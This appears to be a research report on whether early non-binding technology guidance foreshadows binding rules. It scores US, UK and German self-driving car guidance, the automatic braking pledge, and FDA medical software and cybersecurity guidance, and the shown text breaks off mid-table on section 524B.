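# Does early non-binding technology guidance predict later binding rules?

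## What non-binding guidance is and how to tell whether it foreshadowed law

Non-binding guidance is advice that a public body publishes but cannot enforce. It can be a set of principles, a recommended practice, a voluntary code, or a pledge that companies sign at a government's invitation. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order whose breach carries a legal penalty. Governments first responded to self-driving cars, drones, medical software, personal data, internet-connected devices, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence largely with guidance, and in some of these fields binding law came later. How well the guidance predicted the law matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on following new guidance.

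Scholars have a wider term, soft law, for every norm that sets expectations without legal force behind it. Gary Marchant, in *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts private standards, professional guidelines and certification programs among its forms, as well as codes and principles. Guidance is the part of soft law that a public body issues or sponsors. The narrower word suits a question about prediction, since a government's own document may show where that government is heading, while an engineering society's standard shows much less. (Standards can still reach the statute book by another road. As Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, point out, firms need not comply with one unless a government incorporates it into law.)

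### American practice

A US agency can make binding rules only on subjects where Congress has given it the legal authority to do so, and it normally has to follow a set procedure called rulemaking. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* gives the steps. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, citing its legal authority and setting out the proposal or the issues. Anyone interested may send in comments. After considering them, the agency adopts a final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. It normally has to publish the text at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

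"Interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" are exempt from these requirements. In the first, an agency explains how it reads a law it administers. In the second, it tells the public how it means to use its discretion. Together they make up most of what Americans call guidance. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, an agency cannot bring an enforcement action for breach of either one and has to cite a statute or regulation instead.

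In January 1973, during a natural gas shortage, the Federal Power Commission issued a policy statement on which customers pipelines should cut off first. The commission ranked customers by how they used the gas, giving less weight to their contracts, and took no comments beforehand. Electricity companies, which the ranking put among the first to be cut off, argued that the statement was a binding rule and so required public comment. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), holding that a policy statement sets no "binding norm". Whenever the commission applied the ranking to a particular pipeline, it would have to defend the ranking as if the statement had never been published.

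Judge MacKinnon also wrote in that case that a policy statement, "like a press release, presages an upcoming rulemaking" or else announces the course an agency will follow in future individual decisions. The commission apparently meant to do the second, settling its policy pipeline by pipeline without a general rule. An agency can therefore publish guidance in good faith, act on it, and never write a rule.

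The line between the two categories is hard to draw in practice. Ronald Levin, in *Rulemaking and the guidance exemption*, suggests that disputes over it may be the most frequently litigated issue of rulemaking procedure in the federal courts. Public comment does not settle it, because a 2007 White House bulletin told agencies to seek comments on economically significant guidance too. Some courts ask whether a penalty could follow from breach of the document itself. Others look at its practical effect. For tracing what became law, the penalty test is the better one. Under a practical-effect test, a document that every firm obeyed would count as law from the day it came out, and there would be nothing left for it to foreshadow. (Firms do often obey such documents, which may be one of the reasons some of them harden.)

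### European practice

The European Union separates binding from non-binding acts by type. Article 288 of its treaty, in the consolidated text (European Union, 2012), lists five. A regulation binds everyone directly, a directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the means, and a decision binds those it addresses. Recommendations and opinions "shall have no binding force". The EU also uses guidelines, codes of conduct and communications, which are not on that list. *Drafting EU Soft Law Instruments as Persuasive Governance Tools* reports more than 25 such labels and notes that the treaties never use the term "soft law".

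In 2014, Belgium sued to annul a European Commission recommendation on protecting online gamblers, calling the formally non-binding text "a hidden directive". The recommendation gave detailed advice on player accounts, advertising and the text of gambling websites, and asked member states to report back by fixed dates. Advocate General Michal Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on the appeal, largely sided with Belgium. He argued that a reasonable reader of such a precise text would feel expected to comply, so judges should be able to review it. The court disagreed in February 2018, holding that the power to issue recommendations is a power "to exhort and to persuade", separate from the power to bind.

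European guidance carries slightly more legal weight than that phrase suggests. The earlier *Grimaldi* judgment requires national courts to take recommendations into consideration when they decide cases. The case note *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review* (2018) calls it inconsistent that nobody can challenge a recommendation, because it does not bind, yet judges must consider it. Still, there is no penalty for departing from a recommendation, so recommendations count as guidance.

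### Guidance before a law and guidance after it

Bobek's opinion also separates pre-legislative soft law from post-legislative soft law. Post-legislative guidance explains a law already in force, as when a regulator publishes examples of what "adequate security" means in a statute that demands it. This guidance cannot foreshadow the statute, because the statute came first. Much guidance is of this kind. The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Guidance Documents Invite Backdoor Rulemaking* (2026), a critical account from an advocacy group, reports more than 73,000 US federal guidance documents in fall 2020 and almost 110,000 by summer 2022, and describes guidance as agencies' advice on laws they already enforce. A random sample of these documents would be a poor test of how often guidance turns into law, because most of them would be explaining existing law.

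Pre-legislative guidance can foreshadow law. Bobek described how "the soft law of today becomes the hard law of tomorrow". If several governments are already following a recommendation when formal lawmaking begins, each will push for the solution it has adopted.

*Grimaldi* also gives a reason to doubt that guidance will lead to binding law. The court observed that EU institutions generally issue recommendations when they lack the power to bind or do not think binding rules appropriate. The gambling recommendation fits this pattern, since the Commission explained that it had not considered specific legislation appropriate and that a recommendation could take effect at once. Guidance therefore tends to appear where binding law is unavailable or unwanted. Whether this outweighs the reasons to expect law to follow depends on the record.

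Some existing law usually covers a new technology in general terms, so guidance counts as coming first if no binding rule yet required the specific conduct it recommends. For example, a 2016 document about driverless cars counts as coming first, rather than as an interpretation of a 1960s road safety act, unless the act already required what the document recommends.

### Three questions and five scores

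"Did guidance predict binding rules?" runs together three things that can come apart:

- Did a binding rule on the same subject follow?
- Did that rule carry the guidance's content?
- How many years did it take?

A government might advise companies to submit to outside testing and then pass a statute forbidding regulators to demand it. A binding rule would have followed the guidance, perhaps quickly, but anyone who had prepared for the guidance would have prepared for the wrong thing. The scores below combine the first two questions, and the lag measures the third. The lag is the number of years between the guidance and the first binding rule that adopts its content. It ends when a legislature enacts the statute or an agency issues the final rule. Published proposals do not count because they are not binding.

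| Score | What happened to the guidance |
|---|---|
| Codified | A government later wrote its main content into a binding rule |
| Partly codified | A government later made only some of its provisions binding, or bound only some of the people it addressed |
| Persisted | It is still in use, with no binding rule behind it |
| Dropped | The issuer withdrew it or let it lapse, and no binding rule took its place |
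| Reversed | A government later adopted a binding rule that points the other way |

A document that was followed by a binding rule is also marked "rolled back" if a legislature, agency or court later repealed, annulled, narrowed or delayed that rule. The mark does not change the document's score. If guidance became law in 2015 and a new government repealed that law in 2018, for example, someone forecasting the chance of a rule needs to see both events.

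Law can soften as well as harden. In *Explaining the transformations of law*, a conference paper on the European Union, Saurugger and Terpan (2019) placed legal acts on a scale from soft to hard and tracked movement in both directions. Member states loosened the EU's budget limits after France and Germany broke them in 2002 and 2003, then made them much stricter than the originals after the financial crisis. A study of these limits would therefore have found softening if it ended in 2005 but hardening if it ended in 2012.

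Guidance can predict a later law without causing it. For example, a ministry may issue advice and a legislature may later pass a statute because both are responding to the same concern.

### An invented example

Suppose a transport ministry publishes a guide to sidewalk delivery robots in 2010. It asks operators to keep a human ready to stop each robot, hold speeds below walking pace, insure the machines, and report every collision. Operators who ignore it face no penalty.

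In 2014 the ministry proposes a regulation, but the guide's score is still "persisted". In 2016 the ministry issues the final version, which makes the speed limit and the collision reports compulsory from 2018 and leaves out the human supervisor and the insurance. The guide's score becomes "partly codified", with a lag of six years. In 2019 a court annuls the reporting duty, and the score changes to "partly codified, rolled back".

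If the regulation had included the supervisor, the speed limit and the reports, and left out only insurance, the guide would score "codified", because the regulation would contain its main content. Deciding what counts as main content takes judgment, not just a count of provisions. If the guide's whole purpose was human supervision, a regulation with the other three items but no supervisor would score only "partial". If the ministry had withdrawn the guide in 2016 without replacing it, the guide would score "dropped". If parliament had passed a statute that year barring any requirement for a human supervisor, the guide would score "reversed".

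The same scoring applies to permissive guidance, but in the opposite direction. A document telling hobbyists that they may fly a machine without permission scores "reversed" if a regulation later requires permission.

### Doubtful cases

The unit of analysis is one document in one jurisdiction. Whole policy fields are too coarse, because a field usually contains several documents with different outcomes. *Ever more soft law?*, which introduces a dataset of thousands of EU acts from 2004 to 2019, measures the proportion of policy that is binding in each of seven sectors. That is useful for other purposes, but a sector can gain many regulations that are unrelated to its old recommendations. Single provisions are too fine, because a long document would count far more than a short one. Saurugger and Terpan also coded acts for their scale, rather than whole policies or individual norms.

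The same guidance can score differently in different jurisdictions. A Court of Justice of the European Union press release describes guidelines from the EU's banking authority that a French regulator made applicable in France by its own notice. Lieve Lowet notes that this notice made compliance enforceable there. The guidelines would score "persisted" for the EU and "codified" for France. When an international body issues principles, each country or bloc gets its own score, and a law in one does not determine the score in another.

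A rule that binds only public bodies, or that covers only what they may buy, scores "partly codified" if the guidance also addressed private firms. If the guidance addressed only public bodies, binding them is full codification. An instruction that officials can ignore without legal consequence counts as more guidance.

State laws in a federal country are the most awkward case. They are recorded separately and don't change the score of federal guidance. One could argue that a California statute partly codifies a federal document because it binds some of the people the document addressed. But the United States has fifty state legislatures, and at least one will pass a law on almost any prominent subject, so counting state laws would give nearly all federal guidance the same score. Excluding them is the stricter reading, and it will understate how much binding law a company faces.

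### Why "no rule yet" is not "reversed"

"Persisted" is a provisional score, unlike "codified" and "reversed." Scores are as of early December 2026, when a document from 2023 has had about three years to become law and one from 1980 has had forty-six. Statisticians call such observations censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event had its full chance to happen. If a typical lag is ten years, many recent documents would be marked "persisted" even if all of them would eventually become law. Counting them as failures would make recent guidance look far less predictive than older guidance only because it is newer.

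Guidance counts as "reversed" only when someone with the power to make binding rules uses that power against it. A contrary non-binding document is not enough. For example, in February 2025 the US Attorney General issued the Department of Justice memorandum *Reinstating the Prohibition on Improper Guidance Documents* (2025), which rescinded a 2021 memorandum on how the department issues and uses guidance and warned staff that guidance breaks the law when it substitutes for rulemaking. Because the new memorandum calls itself guidance and states that it creates no enforceable rights, the 2021 memorandum is scored as "dropped".

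## Self-driving cars and automatic braking

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for new cars in the United States. It has published advice on self-driving cars since 2013, but by the fall of 2026 it had no rule on how well such a car must drive. In 2016 it sponsored a pledge by carmakers to fit automatic brakes, which later became a binding standard. Both efforts involved the same agency, the same statute and many of the same companies, so they are about as close to a controlled comparison as this subject offers.

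### Federal advice, 2013 to 2020

In May 2013 NHTSA issued its first document, a policy statement for the states, which license drivers and write traffic law. It advised them to allow self-driving cars on public roads only for testing, with a qualified driver in the driver's seat. By January 2016 the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, was calling that advice outdated.

The *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of September 2016 was far more ambitious and was aimed mainly at companies. NHTSA asked each company to submit a 15-point safety assessment before putting a new system on public roads. Many points concerned engineering: where and when the car can drive itself, how it detects and responds to other road users, what it does when something fails, and how the company tested all this. Others covered privacy, cybersecurity, ethics, consumer education, and the recording and sharing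 of crash data.

The department hinted in the policy that some of the guidance might become binding. The Technology Liberation Front's *DOT's Driverless Cars Guidance* (2016), a critical blog post published the same day, collected the relevant passages. The department called the guidance "not mandatory" but wrote that NHTSA might later propose making some elements "mandatory and binding". It asked companies to report voluntarily on how they had followed the guidance, and added that a future rulemaking might make these reports compulsory. It also asked states not to write the guidance into their own laws. The blog post described the approach as government by "agency threats" and warned that it could lead to official approval of cars before sale. Ten years later, there was still no federal approval requirement.

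In September 2017, a new administration replaced the policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which had 12 safety elements and left out privacy, ethics and vehicle registration. It no longer asked companies to send the government an assessment. They could instead publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment". NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* explains that companies could meet each element by following industry practice, their own practice or any other suitable method. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) reports that 33 companies had provided a self-assessment by March 2026, and that 24 of those assessments were publicly available.

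In the third version, issued in October 2018, the department kept everything voluntary, widened the scope to commercial trucks and announced that it would stop assuming that a driver is human. Many federal standards refer to things only a human driver needs, so the department outlined a plan to update them. The Mercatus Center's *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World*, a sympathetic commentary, contrasted this version with the "far more prescriptive" approach of 2016. In a fourth version, issued with a White House science council in January 2020, the department mostly set out principles and listed what federal agencies were doing, and made few requests of companies.

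Over time, these documents gave less indication that binding rules would follow. The 2016 policy came with an explicit warning of rules to come, but by 2018 the main regulatory promise was to remove obstacles.

### What became binding

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report a crash if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with "Level 2" systems, which steer and brake while the human driver supervises. NHTSA did not need a rulemaking for this because Congress had already given it the power to demand information from companies, with fines for those that refuse.

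The 2016 policy had foreshadowed reporting of the assessments that companies write before putting a system on the road, whereas the order requires reports of crashes afterward. The order does overlap with another of the policy's 15 points, in which NHTSA asked companies to record crash data and make them available to the agency. So part of one point became law, a little under five years after the advice. In April 2025 the department kept the order but narrowed it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department lengthened some reporting deadlines and changed the definition of a reportable crash.

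NHTSA has also finished one rulemaking on automated vehicles. In March 2022 it adapted its crash-protection standards to cars without a conventional driver's position, so that their occupants get the same protection as people in other cars. This fulfilled part of the 2018 promise to update standards that assume a human driver. Ten other rulemakings were unfinished in March 2026, and the agency planned to withdraw one.

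### Two proposals in the last weeks of a term

The first Trump administration and the Biden administration each tried to set up a general framework for automated driving just before leaving office.

In December 2020, seven weeks before the change of administration, NHTSA published *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). This was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, the stage at which an agency asks questions and has no draft rule. NHTSA asked for comment on a way to "objectively define, assess, and manage" the safety of automated driving, and left open whether the result would be a regulation or more guidance. In January 2021 the Department of Transportation released a 38-page plan covering cars and trucks, one of the last things Secretary Elaine Chao announced before resigning, according to FreightWaves' *DOT plots path for automated trucking*. More than five years later,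 NHTSA was still analyzing the comments on its advance notice.

The Biden administration published its own proposal on January 15, 2025, five days before the end of its term. This one had reached the next stage, with actual regulatory text, but NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) describes a "voluntary framework". Companies could opt in, let the agency evaluate their vehicles, and possibly receive exemptions from existing standards in return. In March 2026 the agency was still analyzing those comments as well. (New governments often let their predecessors' late proposals sit.)

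The comments give reason for caution in either direction. Marchant, Martins and Gupta (2026), in *The Hard Law-Soft Law Nexus*, analyzed the responses to both proposals and found stakeholders sharply divided, with about half firmly supporting binding rules and about half firmly supporting soft law. Mixtures of the two also had substantial support. Commenters backed all six mixed models that the article had identified beforehand, plus two more. Marchant, Martins and Gupta conclude that a mixture is the most promising direction.

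People choose whether to comment on a proposed rule, so the split reflects organized opinion rather than public opinion. But agencies face organized opinion when they write rules. An even split over whether to have binding rules leaves an agency open to criticism if it writes one, and support for mixing binding and non-binding measures doesn't establish which parts should be binding.

### The position in late 2026

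In September 2026 the Department of Transportation issued a national strategy for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it supersedes policy statements going back to 2016 and creates no binding obligations. Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, describes it as largely a roadmap of rulemakings, research and guidance already planned or under way. Its aims include "first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

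Work on that standard had barely begun. NHTSA listed the project, numbered 2127-AM99, at the "prerule" stage and scheduled an advance notice for October 2026. It would use the notice only to ask the public how to measure driving performance. The agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things a car must be able to do on the road, and a repeatable test for each. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A rule finished at the end of that term would arrive more than twelve years after the 2016 policy.

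The rules that moved faster in 2026 removed requirements. In March NHTSA proposed changes to its standards on gear shifts, windshield defrosters and wipers for cars with no manual controls. In June it proposed to drop the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake in vehicles that no human will ever drive. Those vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but they would be tested using different procedures (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026). In October it issued a proposal on lighting and other equipment. Carter (2026) describes this proposal as tailored to Tesla and says Tesla is the only company with a car that has no steering wheel (*NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*).

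None of this contradicts the earlier guidance, since no version recommended brake pedals. The 2018 promise to remove obstacles predicted the later rules fairly well, and much better than the 2016 hint about mandatory safety assessments did.

### Why the driving standard is so late

American vehicle regulation depends on objective tests, and nobody has yet produced one for driving. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet every federal standard, without government approval before sale, and NHTSA checks afterward through testing, investigations and recalls. This works only if each standard contains a test that gives the same result whoever runs it, so the governing statute requires standards to be stated in objective terms. Stopping distance is easy to test this way, by braking from a set speed and measuring how far the car travels. Morrison's stated aim for the competence standard is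 to let manufacturers "know with certainty" whether a car passes.

Driving well in traffic is much harder to reduce to such a test. The Congressional Research Service reports that companies, universities and research institutes have not agreed on a method. One option is to count crashes per mile. A review by the robotaxi company Waymo, covering about 7 million miles, found 85% fewer injury-causing crashes and 57% fewer police-reported crashes than with human drivers. But the cars ran only in limited areas, which makes the results hard to compare with ordinary driving, and a software update can change how a car behaves after its crash record is compiled. Other research suggests that a company would need a very large number of miles to show statistically that its cars outperform people, which would be hard to collect before the cars go on sale.

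Another candidate is a "safety case", a documented argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough. Bills now before Congress rely on it. It would fit the variety of real driving better than a test track does, but someone has to judge the argument, and a system built on self-certification has no obvious judge. The law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the resulting standard would be very different from any of its predecessors. The United Nations body on vehicle rules has also drafted a regulation for automated driving, and in early 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on the draft and how it might affect American rules.

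There was also less need for a new standard because most driverless taxis keep their steering wheel and pedals and so meet the existing standards. A company that wants to leave the controls out can apply for an exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year, but NHTSA had granted only one by March 2026. The removals probably came first because existing rules blocked cars without these controls but not cars with them. NHTSA can still act when a car on the road proves dangerous, though a recall starts after something has gone wrong. Waymo, for example, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed.

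Congress has tried to legislate on self-driving cars since 2017. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act that year without opposition, but a companion bill, AV START, cleared its Senate committee and never reached the floor. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* attributes the failure mainly to preemption, the power of a federal law to override state and local ones. Cities, safety advocates and several Democratic senators feared losing control over cars on their own streets. Trial lawyers objected to clauses that could force injured people into private arbitration, and concerns about trucking jobs added to the opposition. Supporters rewrote the bill in December 2018, but leading opponents did not change their position. Another version of the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in 2021, died in committee.

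The 2026 version would override state bans on self-driving cars if the manufacturer has a safety case. It would also write the crash-reporting order into law. In February members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 12 to 11 to advance it. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, but still expected a bipartisan law eventually. The broader vehicle bill that the committee passed in May had no major provisions on self-driving cars.

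Legislation on automated trucks got further. On May 22 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 to approve a highway bill that would require the department to write a safety standard for automated trucks within two years and to formalize crash reporting. Manufacturers would meet the standard with a safety case. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the provisions, though despite its title only the committee had voted. As of mid-June the full House had not taken up the bill, and the Senate committee was reportedly working on its own measure for both cars and trucks.

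State legislatures did not wait. By February 2026, 43 states had enacted laws about automated vehicles, none of which count toward the federal scores.

### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, announced that 20 carmakers had pledged to make the system standard on virtually all new cars by September 2022. The companies accounted for more than 99% of the US market. NHTSA said the pledge would achieve this three years sooner than a formal rulemaking could.

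The pledge was meant as a substitute for a rule, and for some years it worked as one. But in November 2021 Congress passed an infrastructure law that ordered the Department of Transportation to require automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles and to set minimum performance standards. NHTSA issued the standard, number 127, in April 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply.

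| | 2016 pledge | 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Virtually all new light vehicles from 20 carmakers | Nearly all new light vehicles from every carmaker |
| Braking for other vehicles | Slow the car by a modest amount in tests at 12 and 25 mph | Avoid contact in tests at up to 62 mph, and brake at up to 90 mph |
| Braking for pedestrians | Nothing | Avoid contact, in daylight and in darkness |
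| Deadline | September 2022, later for heavier vehicles | September 2029, later for small manufacturers |
| Consequence of failure | Bad publicity | Recalls and fines |

The pledge was much less demanding than the standard. A car could satisfy it by slowing by 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests, or by 5 mph in both, and might still hit the vehicle in front. Under the standard, a car must avoid contact entirely, even at more than twice the speed. A carmaker that used the pledge to predict the standard would have correctly anticipated the required equipment but greatly underestimated how well it had to work.

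The gap soon led to a lawsuit from the main carmakers' association, which argued in January 2025 that available technology could not meet the 62 mph requirement. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031 and the deadline for small manufacturers to 2032. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that automatic braking is already standard on almost all light vehicles, but that early tests of 2025 models showed difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Despite the title, the extension is still a proposal, with 60 days for public comment. NHTSA also asked for comment on whether the standard is practicable and on the danger of cars braking for no reason, so the final version may change more than the deadlines.

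Congress required automatic braking but did not pass the self-driving bills, partly because a braking test is much like other federal vehicle tests. A car approaches a target at a set speed, and testers see whether it touches the target. By 2021 the equipment was also common, so the requirement was fairly modest, and Congress could include it in a large infrastructure bill. The self-driving bills had none of these advantages, and their supporters also had to fight over state powers.

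### Britain and Germany

In July 2015 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for testing driverless cars. It asked testers to have a driver or operator ready to take over, insure the vehicle, obey traffic law and fit a data recorder. The Automated Vehicles Act, which Parliament passed in May 2024, mainly covers cars that drive themselves in ordinary use rather than in tests. It sets up a system for authorizing these cars, requires them to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and makes a company responsible for how each authorized car drives. The Act did not make the code's central advice binding. The government has updated the code since 2015, but it remains guidance.

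German lawmakers followed their guidance much more closely, adopting its core though not all of it. In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The rules put human life above property and animals, and prohibited choosing between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features. A July 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act wrote both principles into the technical requirements for autonomous vehicles. It also requires official approval before operation and a safe stopping condition when the system cannot continue, which the commission had called for too. One possible reason for the close match is that the ministry had commissioned the advice with legislation in view. German authorities also approve vehicles before use, so the principles did not need to be turned into a track test.

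### Scores

| Document | Score | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy statement, 2013 | Dropped | – | The department declared it outdated in 2016 |
| US *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, 2016 | Partly codified, rolled back | 5 years | Crash reporting became compulsory in 2021 and narrower in 2025 |
| US *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, 2017 | Partly codified, rolled back | 4 years | The same order |
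| US third version, 2018 | Partly codified | 3 years | The 2022 rule adapted crash-protection standards |
| US fourth version, 2020 | Dropped | – | The 2026 strategy superseded it |
| US national strategy, 2026 | Persisted | – | Three months old |
| US automatic braking pledge, 2016 | Codified | 8 years | The 2024 standard |
| UK testing code, 2015 | Persisted | – | Still guidance, in an updated form |
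| German ethics report, 2017 | Codified | 4 years | The 2021 amendment |

The December 2020 advance notice and the January 2025 proposal have no score because they were steps in rulemaking rather than guidance. The crash-reporting order has no score because it was binding from the start.

Several of these scores are generous. The 2016 and 2017 documents are scored "partly codified" because of a single order that overlaps with a small part of each, and a stricter reader could mark both "dropped". Since both scores rest on the same order, they should not count as two independent successes. The 2018 version's score is based on the department's promise about its own rules, not on its advice to companies, which never became binding.

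The lag for the braking pledge ends with the 2024 standard because the 2021 statute imposed a duty only on the department, not on carmakers. If NHTSA adopts the delay, the pledge's score will also be marked "rolled back".

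## Medical device software

Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more practical force than NHTSA's advice on driverless cars, because makers of many medical devices need the FDA's permission before they can sell, while carmakers certify their own vehicles. A company may depart from the guidance, but it then has to convince FDA reviewers that its own approach also meets the law.

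Under the device statute, a product's intended use determines whether it is a device. Products intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease qualify, and these can include phone apps. FDA's *Mobile Medical Applications* (2015) gives the example of an app that switches on a small light, which is a device if its maker promotes it to doctors for examining patients but not if the maker sells it for general illumination.

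The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Makers of class I devices must register them and follow general manufacturing rules. For most class II devices, the maker must also notify the FDA before sale and show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices need full approval. Much of the FDA's software guidance concerns which programs should not have to meet these requirements.

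### Phone apps

The FDA first addressed software in a 1989 draft policy, which it withdrew in 2005 because medical software had become too varied for the policy. In July 2011 it issued a new draft on phone apps. It finalized that guidance in September 2013, according to Cooley's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Regarding Mobile Medical Applications*, and reissued it in 2015.

The agency sorted apps into three groups. Apps in the first group are not devices. Those in the second could harm a patient if they failed, such as an app that controls an insulin pump or analyzes heart signals, and the agency said it would regulate these like the equivalent hardware. Those in the third might meet the definition of a device but posed little risk. For these it announced "enforcement discretion", meaning that it would not pursue makers who ignored the device rules. The agency noted that this did not change the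 law, so makers of low-risk apps were relying on a policy that a later commissioner could withdraw.

In December 2016 Congress made much of that promise permanent through Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) lists the examples whose status changed as a result. The 2015 edition of the apps guidance had named seven kinds of low-risk app.

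| Apps the FDA chose not to regulate | Position after the 2016 Act |
|---|---|
| Coaching for patients who manage a disease | Can still be a device; the FDA still holds back |
| Simple tools for recording health information | Not a device |
| Information about a patient's condition or treatment | Not a device |
| Tools for showing a possible condition to a doctor | Mostly not a device, but an app for photographing wounds still is |
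| Simple calculators and similar aids for clinicians | Can still be a device; the FDA still holds back |
| Access to health records | Not a device if a government program has certified the records software |
| Transfer, storage and display of device data | Not a device, unless the software interprets the data |

Five of the seven became law in whole or in part. Congress also excluded hospital administrative software and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle but has no link to disease, such as calorie counters and sleep trackers for healthy people.

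The statute and the guidance differ in some details. Congress was more lenient than the FDA on laboratory information systems, which store and process test results. The FDA had kept applying its manufacturing-quality rules to them, but FDAnews' *Software Exclusions, Breakthrough Devices Featured in 21st Century Cures Act* reported that the Act freed them from every requirement. Congress was stricter about patient records, excluding only certified systems. The FDA responded by announcing that it would not enforce the rules against uncertified ones either, so their makers still depend on its discretion. The agency can also regulate an excluded function again if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely and follows a set procedure.

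The rules for software that only passes on data from medical devices loosened gradually. Until 2011 it belonged in class III with the riskiest devices. That year the FDA moved it to class I by regulation, in 2015 it stopped enforcing the class I requirements, and in 2016 Congress declared that the software was not a device. The FDA updated its regulations to match in 2021.

The apps guidance did predict a binding rule, but that rule reduced regulation. *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation of Stand Alone*, by the lawyers Shapiro and Newberger (2017), notes the reduction in its title. Codification only fixes in law what the guidance already contained, although people who ask whether guidance will "become law" usually have new duties in mind. If the guidance promised restraint, codifying it takes away the agency's freedom to withdraw that promise. A company that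 read the 2013 guidance as an early warning of tighter rules for calorie counters would have been wrong, even though the guidance is scored as "codified".

### Decision support

The Cures Act also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions, if it meets four conditions. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), one condition is that the software must not analyze medical images or signals. Another is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation themselves, so they need not rely primarily on the software.

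In 2022 the FDA issued final guidance on what the conditions mean. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, thought the agency had added limits not in the statute. One dispute was over software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options.

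On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance with a looser version. The agency will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment (National Law Review, *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health*, 2026). Gonzalez and Newberger call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). On January 7, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on how to evaluate medical software clinically (Sheppard Mullin, *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, 2026).

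The decision-support guidance gets no score because it explains a statute that came first. But it shows the limits of writing regulatory restraint into law. Congress wrote the exclusion in 2016, and ten years later its practical reach still depended on how the agency's leadership at the time interpreted four conditions.

### Device cybersecurity

In cybersecurity the law added duties. In FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2014), the agency asked makers to design security into their devices and to document it when applying for permission to sell. An existing regulation already required makers to validate software and analyze risks, but no rule dealt specifically with hacking. The agency asked for five things:

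- a list of the security risks considered, with a justification for each control
- a table linking the controls to the risks
- a summary of the plan for updates and patches
- a summary of how the maker keeps the software free of tampering until it leaves the maker's control
- instructions for users on measures such as antivirus software

A second guidance document, issued in December 2016, dealt with devices already on the market. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Postmarket Management of Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2017) says it covered how makers should "monitor, identify, and address" weaknesses. The agency also recommended coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which lets outsiders report a flaw to the maker before it becomes public. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FDA's Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2017) lists such disclosure among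 the elements of a good security program.

The FDA soon concluded that non-binding guidance was not enough. In a 2018 safety plan, it said it would consider seeking power to require devices that makers can patch, disclosure procedures, and a "software bill of materials", which lists the components inside a program so that hospitals can check whether a new flaw affects them. In spring 2022 it asked Congress for such power. *FDA's legislative wish list includes device cybersecurity, a generic exclusivity fix* (Al-Faruque, 2022) reported that the agency believed it lacked adequate authority to make companies deal with cybersecurity.

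Congress passed cybersecurity requirements for medical devices in December 2022 as part of a year-end spending package. They appear in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, usually known as section 524B, and took effect 90 days after enactment.

| Subject | Guidance | Section 524B |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the design | List risks, justify controls and link the two (2014) | Maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and submit the information the FDA requires |
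| Patches | Summarize the plan (2014) | Release them on a regular cycle, and as soon as possible for critical flaws |
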